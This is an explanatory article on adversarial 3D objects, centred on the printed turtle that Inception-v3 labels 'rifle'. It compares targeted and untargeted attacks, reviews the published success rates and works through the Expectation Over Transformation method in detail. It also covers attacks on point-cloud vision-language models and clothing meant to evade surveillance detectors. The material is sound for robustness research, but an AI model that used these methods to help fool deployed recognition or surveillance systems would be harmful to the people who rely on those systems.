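# Adversarial 3D objects that force a chosen label from any viewpoint

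## What the turtle experiment set out to show

An adversarial object is a physical or digital 3D object deliberately altered so that a computer-vision model mislabels pictures of it while people still recognise it. The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle from 2017. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled most photographs of it "rifle", whichever side they were taken from. The makers changed the turtle's surface colours but not its shape. Inception-v3 recognised a print in the original colours as a turtle every time.

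Researchers already knew how to fool a classifier by editing an image file, but many doubted that the trick would matter in a world where cameras move. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, presented the turtle as the answer to that doubt. Work on adversarial objects has since spread well beyond toys. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists the turtle before later attacks that used camouflage and painted vehicles, and *Tex3D* (2026) uses the same idea to attack models that control robots. Defences have not caught up, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still calls the problem a well-known challenge that needs more research.

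### Scores, gradients and textures

A classifier scores an image for each label in a fixed list. Inception-v3 takes its list from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with a thousand categories, five of which are turtles. The scores add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, and the label with the highest score is the model's answer. The copy of Inception-v3 that Athalye and colleagues used labels 78% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

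The model takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, and a small change to any of them slightly changes the score for every label. The gradient of a score records how fast that score would rise as each number increased. Together, these rates give the direction in which changing the picture raises the score fastest. Software computes the gradient in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, but an attacker uses it to change the picture while the network stays fixed.

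Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found how little change this takes, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the results. Given an image $x$ and a label $l$ chosen in advance, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

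Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the allowed range. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser. The network labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", though the pictures were barely distinguishable from the originals.

Why should tiny changes have such a large effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ (now a different $m$). Move every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by $\epsilon m n$. Double the number of pixels and the possible rise doubles, although no single pixel has moved any further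 than before. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big)$$

The cost $J$ is large when the model gives the true label $y_{true}$ a low score. The step raises $J$, so it pushes the picture away from the right answer. This attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a target label the attacker chose beforehand. For this, the attacker replaces $y_{true}$ with the target label in $J$ and steps in the opposite direction, which lowers $J$.

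All of these methods need the gradient, so they need access to the model's internals, which researchers call the white-box setting. NIST's broad definition also includes access to the training data and the architecture. Athalye and colleagues needed only the scores and their gradients, which anyone can compute for a public model like Inception-v3.

Graphics software stores a 3D object's shape as a mesh, corner points joined into triangles, and its colours as a texture, a flat image that wraps around the mesh. Each corner of each triangle has a matching position on the texture, so recolouring one spot of the texture changes the corresponding patch of the object in every view that shows it. An attacker who edits an image file chooses the pixels that reach the classifier directly, but the maker of an adversarial turtle controls only the texture. The pixels then also depend on where the camera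 stands, how far away it is and what light falls on the object.

### Printed pictures, photographed straight on

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to test adversarial images outside the computer, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer next to the untouched originals, and photographed the sheets with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to their original square. They did not carefully control lighting or distance, but they pointed the camera "approximately straight at the page", and the straightening step undid much of the remaining tilt and change of size.

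Many of the alterations still worked after the pictures were photographed. When the fast method changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, Inception-v3 labelled 36% of the photographed adversarial pictures correctly. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker could expect about two thirds of such pictures to fool the model. Some of these mistakes are ordinary errors, since the model also mislabelled 20% of the photographed originals.

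They also defined the destruction rate, a measure that later work adopted. Among pictures that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, it is the share that the model labels correctly again after some transformation, here printing and photographing. At the same limit of 16, the rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 40% for an iterative method, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one. It was 72% for a third, targeted method, which aimed at the label the model had considered least likely for the picture. With a limit of 4, the targeted method's rate was 90%.

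So the alterations that looked strongest on the computer were the least likely to survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods find subtle patterns tuned to exact pixel values, and that printing and photographing blur these patterns away. Tests with simulated distortions were consistent with this explanation. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted examples and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made by iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues scored the photographs only as classified correctly or incorrectly, so their results do not show how often a photograph received the target label.

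### The stop-sign objection

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these photographs didn't account for how people and cars move around objects. A self-driving car approaching a stop sign records it many times, from changing distances and angles. If an altered sign fools the model only within a narrow range of distances, the model will still be right on most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will find the sign.

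Lu and colleagues photographed 180 stop signs from a car. They altered 100 of the pictures to fool YOLO, a detector, and 30 others to fool a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves. A detector finds and labels objects within a scene, while a classifier gives one answer for the whole image. They used three methods to compute the alterations: the fast method, the iterative method and L-BFGS. Then they printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a real sign a few metres from a car. Their main measure was the relative detection rate, which is the share of altered signs that the model found divided by the share of clean signs it found at the same distance, so a rate of 100% means the alteration had no effect.

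| Model attacked | Signs | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clean, share found | 65% | 28% |
| Detector | Fast, relative rate | 88% | 104% |
| Detector | Iterative, relative rate | 45% | 96% |
| Detector | L-BFGS, relative rate | 52% | 118% |
| Classifier | Clean, share found | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | Fast, relative rate | 70% | 23% |
| Classifier | Iterative, relative rate | 60% | 67% |
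| Classifier | L-BFGS, relative rate | 100% | 113% |

Lu and colleagues stressed the result of the iterative attack on the detector, which cut detection to 45% of the clean rate at half a metre but only to 96% at a metre and a half. They attributed the difference to resolution, since the sign covers fewer pixels from further away and the fine pattern disappears.

It is worth looking at what goes into those two percentages. The detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 m and 27% at 1.5 m, which is practically no change. What collapsed was its performance on clean signs, from 65% to 28%. At the longer distance it missed most signs whether or not anyone had tampered with them, and that leaves an attack little room to show an effect. The destruction rate makes a better case for Lu and colleagues, because it leaves out signs that the detector missed even when clean. It rose from 32% to 86%.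 (Even so, the signs that remain at 1.5 m are presumably the easiest ones to detect.)

Unlike the other attacks in the table, the fast attack on the classifier grew stronger with distance, and the relative rate fell from 70% to 23%. Lu and colleagues noted that the patterns computed against the classifier were coarser, and so probably easier for a camera to pick up from further away. They concluded that an alteration works best at a particular distance, which need not be the nearest. The test used 30 signs, though, so the figure at 1.5 m is based on about two altered signs found, compared with nine clean ones.

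They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector at two frames a second. The altered signs rarely fooled it. In one run it detected a sports ball in two frames, which Lu and colleagues attributed to low resolution and the detector's natural errors. They acknowledged that their evidence on angle was more limited. It came from one altered sign, which the detector labelled a toilet from one angle at about 20 cm and a stop sign from every other angle.

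The experiments support the limited claim that the attack methods of the time, which ignored the camera's position, often failed when the camera moved. Lu and colleagues allowed much larger pixel changes than Kurakin and colleagues had, up to 51, to make the attacks more likely to succeed. But their attack on the detector tried to suppress the network's entire output, including numbers unrelated to stop signs, and they conceded that this may have weakened it. The experiments also could not show that a better method would fail. Lu and colleagues were more careful on this point in the text than in their title, and asked whether anyone could build examples "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity of little practical importance.

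### Two replies

The first reply came about a week later, on 17 July 2017, when OpenAI published *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post by Anish Athalye, who was later the turtle paper's lead author. Athalye (2017) began by accepting the observation. The post showed a picture of a tabby cat, altered in the standard way so that Inception-v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. For a picture 300 pixels wide, that adds little more than half a pixel to the width.

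This is consistent with the previous year's finding that some printed adversarial pictures still worked when photographed with a phone. Most of those pictures were made with the crude, untargeted method, while the cat was a targeted example, the kind Kurakin and colleagues had found most fragile.

Athalye then had the program score the cat at many randomly chosen sizes, instead of as one fixed picture, and look for a single alteration that worked at all of them. The resulting picture kept its wrong label at every size in the chosen range, even when the program could recolour only the cat. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation produced a picture that withstood those as well, including new random draws that the optimisation had not used. The fragility that Lu and colleagues had measured therefore came from the method used to make the images, at least for a classifier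 and a flat image. Athalye did not test a detector or a printed sign, and the post gave examples without success rates.

A flat picture is also an easy case. Tilting or enlarging it moves its pixels in a regular way, whereas walking around a solid object hides some parts and reveals others. LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, published on 31 October 2017, extended the reply to solid objects. It opened with a picture of another tabby cat, which was labelled "guacamole" until a slight rotation restored the right label, and objected that some researchers had dismissed real-world adversarial examples because of such failures. It then presented a turtle that Inception-v3 labelled "rifle" and a baseball that it labelled "espresso". LabSix announced that the objects fooled the network "no matter how" anyone looked at them. This claim was somewhat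 too strong, since the network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball "espresso" less often.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Its claim was more exact than that of the earlier version, which spoke of a real threat to practical systems. The 2018 abstract said the work demonstrated the existence of such objects in the physical world. The earlier July question had been whether they exist, and two printed objects are enough to show that they do. They do not settle whether such an object would fool an approaching car. Inception-v3 is a classifier, not a detector, and although the optimisation covered every rotation of the turtle, it varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas the two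 distances in the stop-sign experiment differed by a factor of three.

The turtle experiment also went further than the question required, because any wrong label would have satisfied Lu and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues chose their target labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, so they could not pick a label that the classifier already tended to confuse with the object. They also counted all five of ImageNet's turtle categories as correct, so mistaking one kind of turtle for another did not count as an error.

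## Forcing a chosen label compared with causing any error

Write $C(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to a picture $x$, and $y$ for the true label. An untargeted attack looks for an altered picture $x'$ with

$$C(x') \neq y$$

A targeted attack first fixes a target label $t$, different from $y$, and looks for

$$C(x') = t$$

Both attacks must also keep $x'$ close to $x$ by some stated measure. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since anyone could get the label "rifle" by swapping in a picture of a rifle.

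Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, because $t$ is a wrong label. But if an attacker wants a turtle labeled "rifle" and the classifier labels it "jellyfish", the attack has succeeded only in the untargeted sense. The two goals coincide only when the classifier has two labels, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out, because then there is only one wrong label.

### The losses, and an example with invented scores

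A program that follows gradients needs a number to push down, and "the label is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition. An attacker therefore replaces the condition with a loss, a number that falls as the picture gets closer to meeting it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses for targeted attacks. The one they chose uses the classifier's raw scores $Z_i$, before the last step turns them into probabilities. In its simplest form it is

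$$L_{\text{targeted}}(x') = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

This is the lead of the highest-scoring other label over the target, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. The matching loss for an untargeted attack is the lead of the true label over the best wrong one:

$$L_{\text{untargeted}}(x') = \max\Big(0,\ Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x')\Big)$$

An older loss uses the logarithm of a label's probability. Athalye and colleagues used it for the turtle, raising the target label's log-probability, $\log P(t \mid x')$. It works, but when Carlini and Wagner tested it with random target labels on images of handwritten digits, it needed changes about a quarter larger than their preferred loss did.

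Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the raw scores 5.0 for "tabby cat", the correct label, 4.6 for "Egyptian cat" and 1.0 for "guacamole". If these were the only labels, the probabilities would be about 59%, 40% and 1%. To cause any error, an attacker has to close a gap of 0.4. To get "guacamole", the attacker has to close a gap ten times as large, 4.0, and overtake "Egyptian cat" as well. Now suppose the attacker alters the picture so that the score for "tabby cat" falls to 0.9 and the others stay the same. The untargeted attack has succeeded, and its loss is zero. But the classifier now answers "Egyptian cat", and the targeted loss is still 3.6, where it will stay however much further the score for "tabby cat" falls.

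The gap in scores is only half of the calculation, because what matters in the end is how far the picture has to move. Close to the original picture, where the scores behave roughly like weighted sums, the shortest change that brings label $i$ level with the true label has a length of about

$$\frac{Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x (Z_y - Z_i)\|_2}$$

The denominator is the rate at which the gap closes. The scores of similar labels may depend on the same features, in which case they rise and fall together and the gap between them closes slowly. If one unit of change narrowed the gap to "Egyptian cat" by 0.1 and the gap to "guacamole" by 2, and the attacker therefore needed 4 units for the first and only 2 for the second, the absurd label would be easier to force.

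Something like this extreme case does happen. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, failed to get misclassified. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, but the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd.

AutoAttack also shows that "targeted" can describe an attack's loss without describing its goal. It aims at one label at a time, but testers use it to find out whether any error is possible. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, adopted targeted attacks after comparing them with untargeted ones, although the untargeted ones did better on handwritten digits. *Tex3D* scores both kinds of attack on robots by how often the robot fails its task, and in one set of tasks the targeted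 attack scored higher, at 85.5% against 81.1%. Because any task failure counted as a success, this result does not show that a chosen outcome is easier to force than an arbitrary one.

### How much more a chosen label costs

Carlini and Wagner compared forcing a chosen label with causing any error on Inception-v3, the classifier that the turtle later fooled. They took 1,000 pictures that it labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would work, using a separate attack for each of three measures of size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

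| Goal | Pixels changed | Euclidean length | Largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| A random target | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| The least likely label | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

All nine combinations succeeded on every picture. With a strong method and full access to the model, the extra difficulty of forcing a chosen label therefore meant a larger change but not a lower success rate. The weaker one-step fast method caused an error on every picture, but it reached a random target on only 2% of them and the least likely label on none. A low targeted success rate may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the classifier.

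Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that forcing a chosen label takes a modestly larger change to the picture than causing any error. They trained classifiers on three sets of pictures at four resolutions, picked the most robust model in each case, and measured the mean squared change needed to succeed on 90% of pictures. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much squared change as untargeted ones on average, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. Taking square roots gives ratios of about 1.5 to 2 and 1.7 to 2.5, which can be compared with those of Carlini and Wagner, who measured the length of the change. Their ratios on Inception-v3 were 3 for a random target and 7 for the least likely label.

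Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of labels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used datasets with 10, 15 and 30 labels, while ImageNet has a thousand. With a thousand labels, at least one is likely to be very close to the true label, while a random one is likely to be far away. Carlini and Wagner's own results on two ten-label datasets fit this explanation, since a random target required a change only 1.3 and 1.9 times as long as the easiest label did.

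Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative extra change needed to force a chosen label, rather than any error, vanishes as pictures gain pixels. Let $V_0$ be the smallest share of the space of all possible pictures that any label occupies. Reaching a chosen label then takes at most a fixed extra distance of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$, whereas the length of a change with a given mean square grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the pictures of each class are spread fairly evenly, but their own measurements show that real classes instead occupy a tiny and shrinking part of the space. In the experiments, the average difference between the size of change needed for a chosen label and for any error shrank at every step up in resolution, but on one set the ratio between the two was 3.5 at the lowest resolution and 3.9 at the highest.

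Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) give a similar comparison for solid objects in *MeshAdv*, though only from one fixed camera position at a time. They took plain-coloured 3D models from seven classes, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, and tried to make Inception-v3 label each class as each of the other six. Recolouring the models succeeded every time. The average colour change was 0.0037 for the easiest of the six targets, 0.013 across all six and 0.032 for the hardest.

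### Some targets are much harder than others

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted attacks on classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with a hundred labels. Against one classifier, attacks succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% when it was "road". Against the other four classifiers listed, "bicycle" succeeded at least 85% of the time and "road" at most 26.5%. The suggested reason is that some labels depend on colours or broad, smooth patterns that an alteration can't easily imitate. That seems plausible for a road, which has little fine detail.

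Similarity between the object and the target may also help. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compared successful and failed attacks on 12 models that take both pictures and text. On every model, the successful attacks had started from pictures slightly more similar to the target. Because the paper grouped the attacks by outcome afterward, this doesn't show that choosing a more similar target would raise the success rate.

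Anyone reporting a targeted result can therefore make it look better by trying several targets and keeping the best. Carlini and Wagner guarded against this by reporting the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target separately. Athalye and colleagues drew their targets at random, so their results describe a typical target rather than the worst case for the attacker. An attacker who needs one particular label could succeed more or less often than they did.

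### The same answer from every side

A solid object adds a requirement that a single picture doesn't have. Let $r_v(T')$ be the picture of an object with altered texture $T'$ under viewing conditions $v$, which cover the camera's position, the light and the noise. Over a range of such conditions, the two goals become two rates:

$$U = \Pr_v\big[C(r_v(T')) \neq y\big], \qquad A = \Pr_v\big[C(r_v(T')) = t\big]$$

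The targeted rate $A$ cannot exceed the untargeted rate $U$, and it can be far lower. If the classifier labels an object "jellyfish" from above, "helmet" from the front and "bucket" from behind, the untargeted rate over those three views is 100%, but the targeted rate is at most one third for any chosen label.

The same texture has to work from every view, but a change that helps the attack from one view can hurt it from another. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes such conflicts even for attacks that only try to stop a detector from finding an object. An untargeted attack can avoid them by causing whichever wrong label is easiest from each side, while a targeted attack needs colours that favour one label from every view.

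Athalye and colleagues tested their two printed objects by walking around them and taking 100 photographs of each, from different sides and heights:

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% | 98% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% | 90% |

The last column adds the first two, and gives the score each object would get as an untargeted attack. On that measure the two look much alike. On the measure that Athalye and colleagues set themselves, the baseball did far worse, missing its target in 41 of 100 photographs. (A purely untargeted attack might have reached 98% and 90% with a fainter pattern, because it wouldn't have spent any of its colour change on getting one particular answer.)

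A larger test in simulation used 10 digital models, with 20 random targets for each. Over 100 random views per object, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average and a correct label in 1.1%. The target-label rate varied widely between objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and was much lower for some objects than for the rest.

A separate experiment used 1,000 flat pictures, which the program rotated, enlarged, shifted and otherwise distorted. The classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. For solid objects, the target rate was 13 points lower, but the error rate was almost the same, at 98.9% compared with 99.1%. The solid objects also needed much stronger alterations, about a hundred times as large by the paper's per-pixel measure of colour difference.

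The simulations also show why an untargeted rate needs a baseline. The classifier mislabelled the unaltered digital objects in 31% of views, so many of the errors counted in that rate would occur without an attack. It gave them the randomly chosen target label in only 0.01% of views, so a high targeted rate is much better evidence that the texture caused the result. The printed turtle and baseball don't have this problem, because the classifier labelled the prints in their original colours correctly every time.

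### Where the misses landed

When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", it usually chose a related label. Athalye and colleagues report that the next most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and then "assault rifle". The classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery" instead of the target, "espresso".

A likely explanation is that the texture raises the scores of other labels along with the target's. Inception-v3 computes all its scores from the same internal features, so colours that raise the score for "rifle" will also raise the scores of labels that depend on similar features. From an awkward angle, one of those labels can score highest. "Holster" and "bakery" are different kinds of things from their targets, but holsters appear in photographs with guns, and bakeries in photographs with coffee. The classifier seems to have learned which things appear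 together as well as what each one looks like. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) also found that a shared context can lead classifiers to confuse labels, and gives examples in which two labels are far apart in meaning but similar in visual pattern. Athalye and colleagues did not test any explanation for their near misses.

Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that many of the errors caused by untargeted attacks are labels similar in meaning to the true one. "Egyptian cat" in the cat example is an error of this kind. Among altered pictures that also fooled a second model, 71% received one of the five labels that had ranked highest for the unaltered picture.

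Two attacks with the same untargeted rate can differ a lot in how wrong the answers are. A turtle classified as a holster is further from correct than a tabby classified as an Egyptian cat. The strict targeted rate can also understate the danger. If a system raised an alarm for any gun, "revolver" and "assault rifle" would serve an attacker as well as "rifle", and the relevant rate for the turtle would lie between its targeted rate of 82% and its untargeted rate of 98%.

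### A wider gap on point clouds

The two rates were 16 percentage points apart for the turtle and 31 for the baseball. Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, found a much wider gap with a different kind of model. PointLLM and GPT4Point answer questions about a 3D object in words. Their input is a point cloud rather than a photograph. In this study, each cloud was a list of 8,192 coloured points in space.

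Liu and Cheung had full access to both models and attacked them by moving the points. Their "vision attack" works on $f(x)$, the internal features that a model computes from a point cloud $x$. The untargeted version makes the altered cloud's features as different as possible from the original's. The targeted version makes them as similar as possible to those of a random object from another category. The "caption attack" instead works on the probability of the words in the answer. Both attacks use a penalty to keep the shape recognisable, and the program adjusts its strength over ten rounds, loosening it after each failure and tightening it after each success.

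They attacked only objects that the model had first identified correctly, and GPT-4 judged whether an answer named the right category. These are the success rates on ModelNet40, a collection of 2,468 objects in 40 categories:

| Model | Attack | Any wrong category | Chosen category |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | Vision | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| PointLLM | Caption | 82.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT4Point | Vision | 92.9% | 17.9% |
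| GPT4Point | Caption | 91.7% | 17.1% |

The targeted attacks did worse even though they bent the objects more. For the vision attack on PointLLM, the average displacement of the cloud was 3.6 times as large as in the untargeted version. (Some of that follows from the procedure, which allows more bending whenever an attempt fails.)

To find out what limited the targeted attacks, Liu and Cheung removed the penalty from the caption attack on PointLLM, but success rose only to 16.0%. When they altered the features directly instead of the points, it rose to 48.9%. They concluded that the main obstacle is the part of the model that turns points into features, which responds so irregularly that small movements of the points rarely lead to a chosen result. Smoothing the alterations also reduced the caption attack's success, from 15.6% without smoothing to 8.2% with it.

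The gap between 14.1% and the turtle's 82% doesn't show that these models are safer, because the experiments differ in several ways. Liu and Cheung changed shapes, while the turtle attack changed colours. A point cloud also describes the whole object at once, so their experiment has no camera and doesn't test viewpoint. The turtle's two rates come from a single attack aimed at "rifle", whereas Liu and Cheung ran a separate attack for each goal. Their targeted vision attack is also narrower than necessary, because any chair would count as a success but the attack is designed to imitate one particular chair. A better method might raise the figure considerably, as the history of the fast method on Inception-v3 suggests. The experiment does show that a model can be easy to confuse but hard to push towards a chosen label with the methods tried so far.

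### Which goal matters to whom

Most later work on vehicles and clothing has dropped the goal of forcing a chosen label. *VFACamou* (2026), which prints patterns for clothing, counts a video frame as a success when the detector misses the person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) cites works such as an "invisibility cloak", a T-shirt for evading person detectors and several designs for hiding from infrared cameras.

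An attacker who wants to avoid detection gains nothing from forcing a particular wrong label. There is probably also a technical reason not to force one. These attacks are meant for detectors that the attacker can't inspect, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) calls transfer between models the most critical hurdle for physical attacks. Chosen labels seem to transfer poorly. When Xiao and colleagues rendered their reshaped objects with a second renderer, about 60% still caused an error, but very few produced the intended label.

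The right measure for assessing a system depends on which output would do harm. If the danger is that the system misses something, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, the untargeted rate is the relevant one, because any wrong answer may be as bad as another. If a specific answer opens a door or sets off an alarm, the targeted rate matters more. Both cases occur in face recognition. *Adversarial Examples* distinguishes dodging, where a person avoids being recognised as themselves, from impersonation, where the system mistakes them for an authorised user.

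If the best attacks on a system rarely cause any error, they can't often cause a chosen error either. But a system that resists targeted attacks may still fail often under untargeted ones. A tester who tried only the targeted vision attack on PointLLM would record a 14.1% success rate and miss that the model gets the category wrong 85.4% of the time when the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

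## Computing the texture by averaging over random views

Colours that make Inception-v3 label the turtle a rifle when the turtle faces the camera may not work from another angle. To get the same label from every side, Athalye and colleagues used a program that takes a few dozen random views at each step, calculates how to recolour the texture to make "rifle" more likely in each one, and applies the average of those changes. They called this method Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), where "expectation" is the statistical term for an average over random draws.

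### From one picture to a range of views

It is easiest to start from an ordinary targeted attack on a flat picture. As before, $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. The target label is now $y_{\text{adv}}$, because $t$ will stand for a transformation. The attack looks for

$$\max_{x'} \ \log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

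$P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The subscript $p$ sets the measure of that change. $p=2$ gives its Euclidean length, and $p=\infty$ gives the largest change to any one of the picture's $d$ values.

The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent, which alternates between changing the picture in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest and pulling back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the range from 0 to 1. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a picture of a cat, with "guacamole" as the target and each value allowed to change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The target's probability was about 1.5% after 10 steps and 99% after 100. But rotating the finished picture by 22.5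 degrees undid the effect, because the formula contains only the upright picture and so the search didn't favor changes that survive a rotation.

EOT replaces the score for one picture with an average over a range of them:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

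Each $t$ is one transformation, such as "rotate by 10 degrees and darken slightly", and $\mathcal{T}$ is the rule for drawing transformations at random. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}$ means the average over such draws. The function $d$ measures the difference between two pictures.

For a solid object, $x$ is the texture, and $t(x)$ is a picture of the object with that texture, seen from a particular angle and distance. The input and output of $t$ are therefore different kinds of things, but the mathematics still works as long as software can compute how each pixel depends on the texture. For any one view, that dependence is roughly linear.

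In the July 2017 version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues compared randomly drawn views with a fixed set, using the picture of the cat, this time with "oil filter" as the target. They wanted the label to hold at every magnification from 1 to 5. The ordinary attack worked only at a magnification of 1. An attack that averaged over five fixed magnifications (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) worked at those five but failed at others in between. Only EOT, which drew magnifications at random from the whole range, worked reliably throughout. A search that uses the same few views at every step can fit those views alone, just as the ordinary attack fits a single picture.

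Athalye also repeated the guacamole attack with EOT, using ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way at each step. It ran for 300 steps and allowed a change four times as large as the original attack did. The resulting picture was labeled guacamole over the whole range of angles.

### A texture with three cells

A small invented example shows what averaging does to a texture. Suppose a texture has three cells, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and all three start at 0.5. View A shows cells 1 and 2, and view B shows cells 2 and 3. In each view, the target's margin is its raw score minus the score of the best other label, so the attack succeeds in that view when the margin is above zero:

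$$m_A = 4x_1 - 4x_2 - 1, \qquad m_B = 4x_2 - 4x_3 - 1$$

Both margins start at −1. An attacker who considers only view A will brighten cell 1 and darken cell 2. With changes of 0.2, the texture becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), which raises the margin in A to 0.6. But the margin in B increases with the brightness of cell 2, so darkening that cell lowers it from −1 to −1.8.

Now average the two margins:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m_A + m_B) = 2x_1 - 2x_3 - 1$$

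Cell 2 drops out of the formula because darkening it raises the margin in A by exactly as much as it lowers the margin in B. Brightening cell 1 and darkening cell 3 raises the average. With changes of size $\delta$, the texture is $(0.5+\delta,\ 0.5,\ 0.5-\delta)$, and both margins equal $4\delta - 1$. Changes of 0.3 give (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and a margin of 0.2 in each view.

Covering both views takes a larger change than covering A alone. For A alone, both of its cells can be set to raise the margin, which is then $8\delta - 1$, so any change above 0.125 is enough. For both views together, the change must exceed 0.25. No choice of colours can lower this threshold, because the two margins always add up to $4(x_1 - x_3) - 2$, which is positive only if cell 1 exceeds cell 3 by more than 0.5.

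| Texture | Largest change | Margin in A | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The last row shows a weakness of averaging raw margins. An attacker gets this result by starting from the texture made for A and then improving the average margin. Cell 2 stays dark at 0.3, since the average doesn't depend on it. The average margin is 0.2, as in the row above, but B still fails because the large margin in A offsets the failure in B.

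EOT averages log-probabilities, which makes that trade harder. The log of a probability is at most zero, so a view that already succeeds can add little to the average, while a view that fails badly can lower it without limit. Suppose the classifier has only two labels, so that a margin $m$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. With the texture made for A, the target has a probability of 65% in A and 14% in B. The gradient weights each view by the probability of the other label, which is 0.35 for A and 0.86 for B. View B now pushes cell 2 up more than twice as hard as A pushes it down, so the cell moves back towards 0.5.

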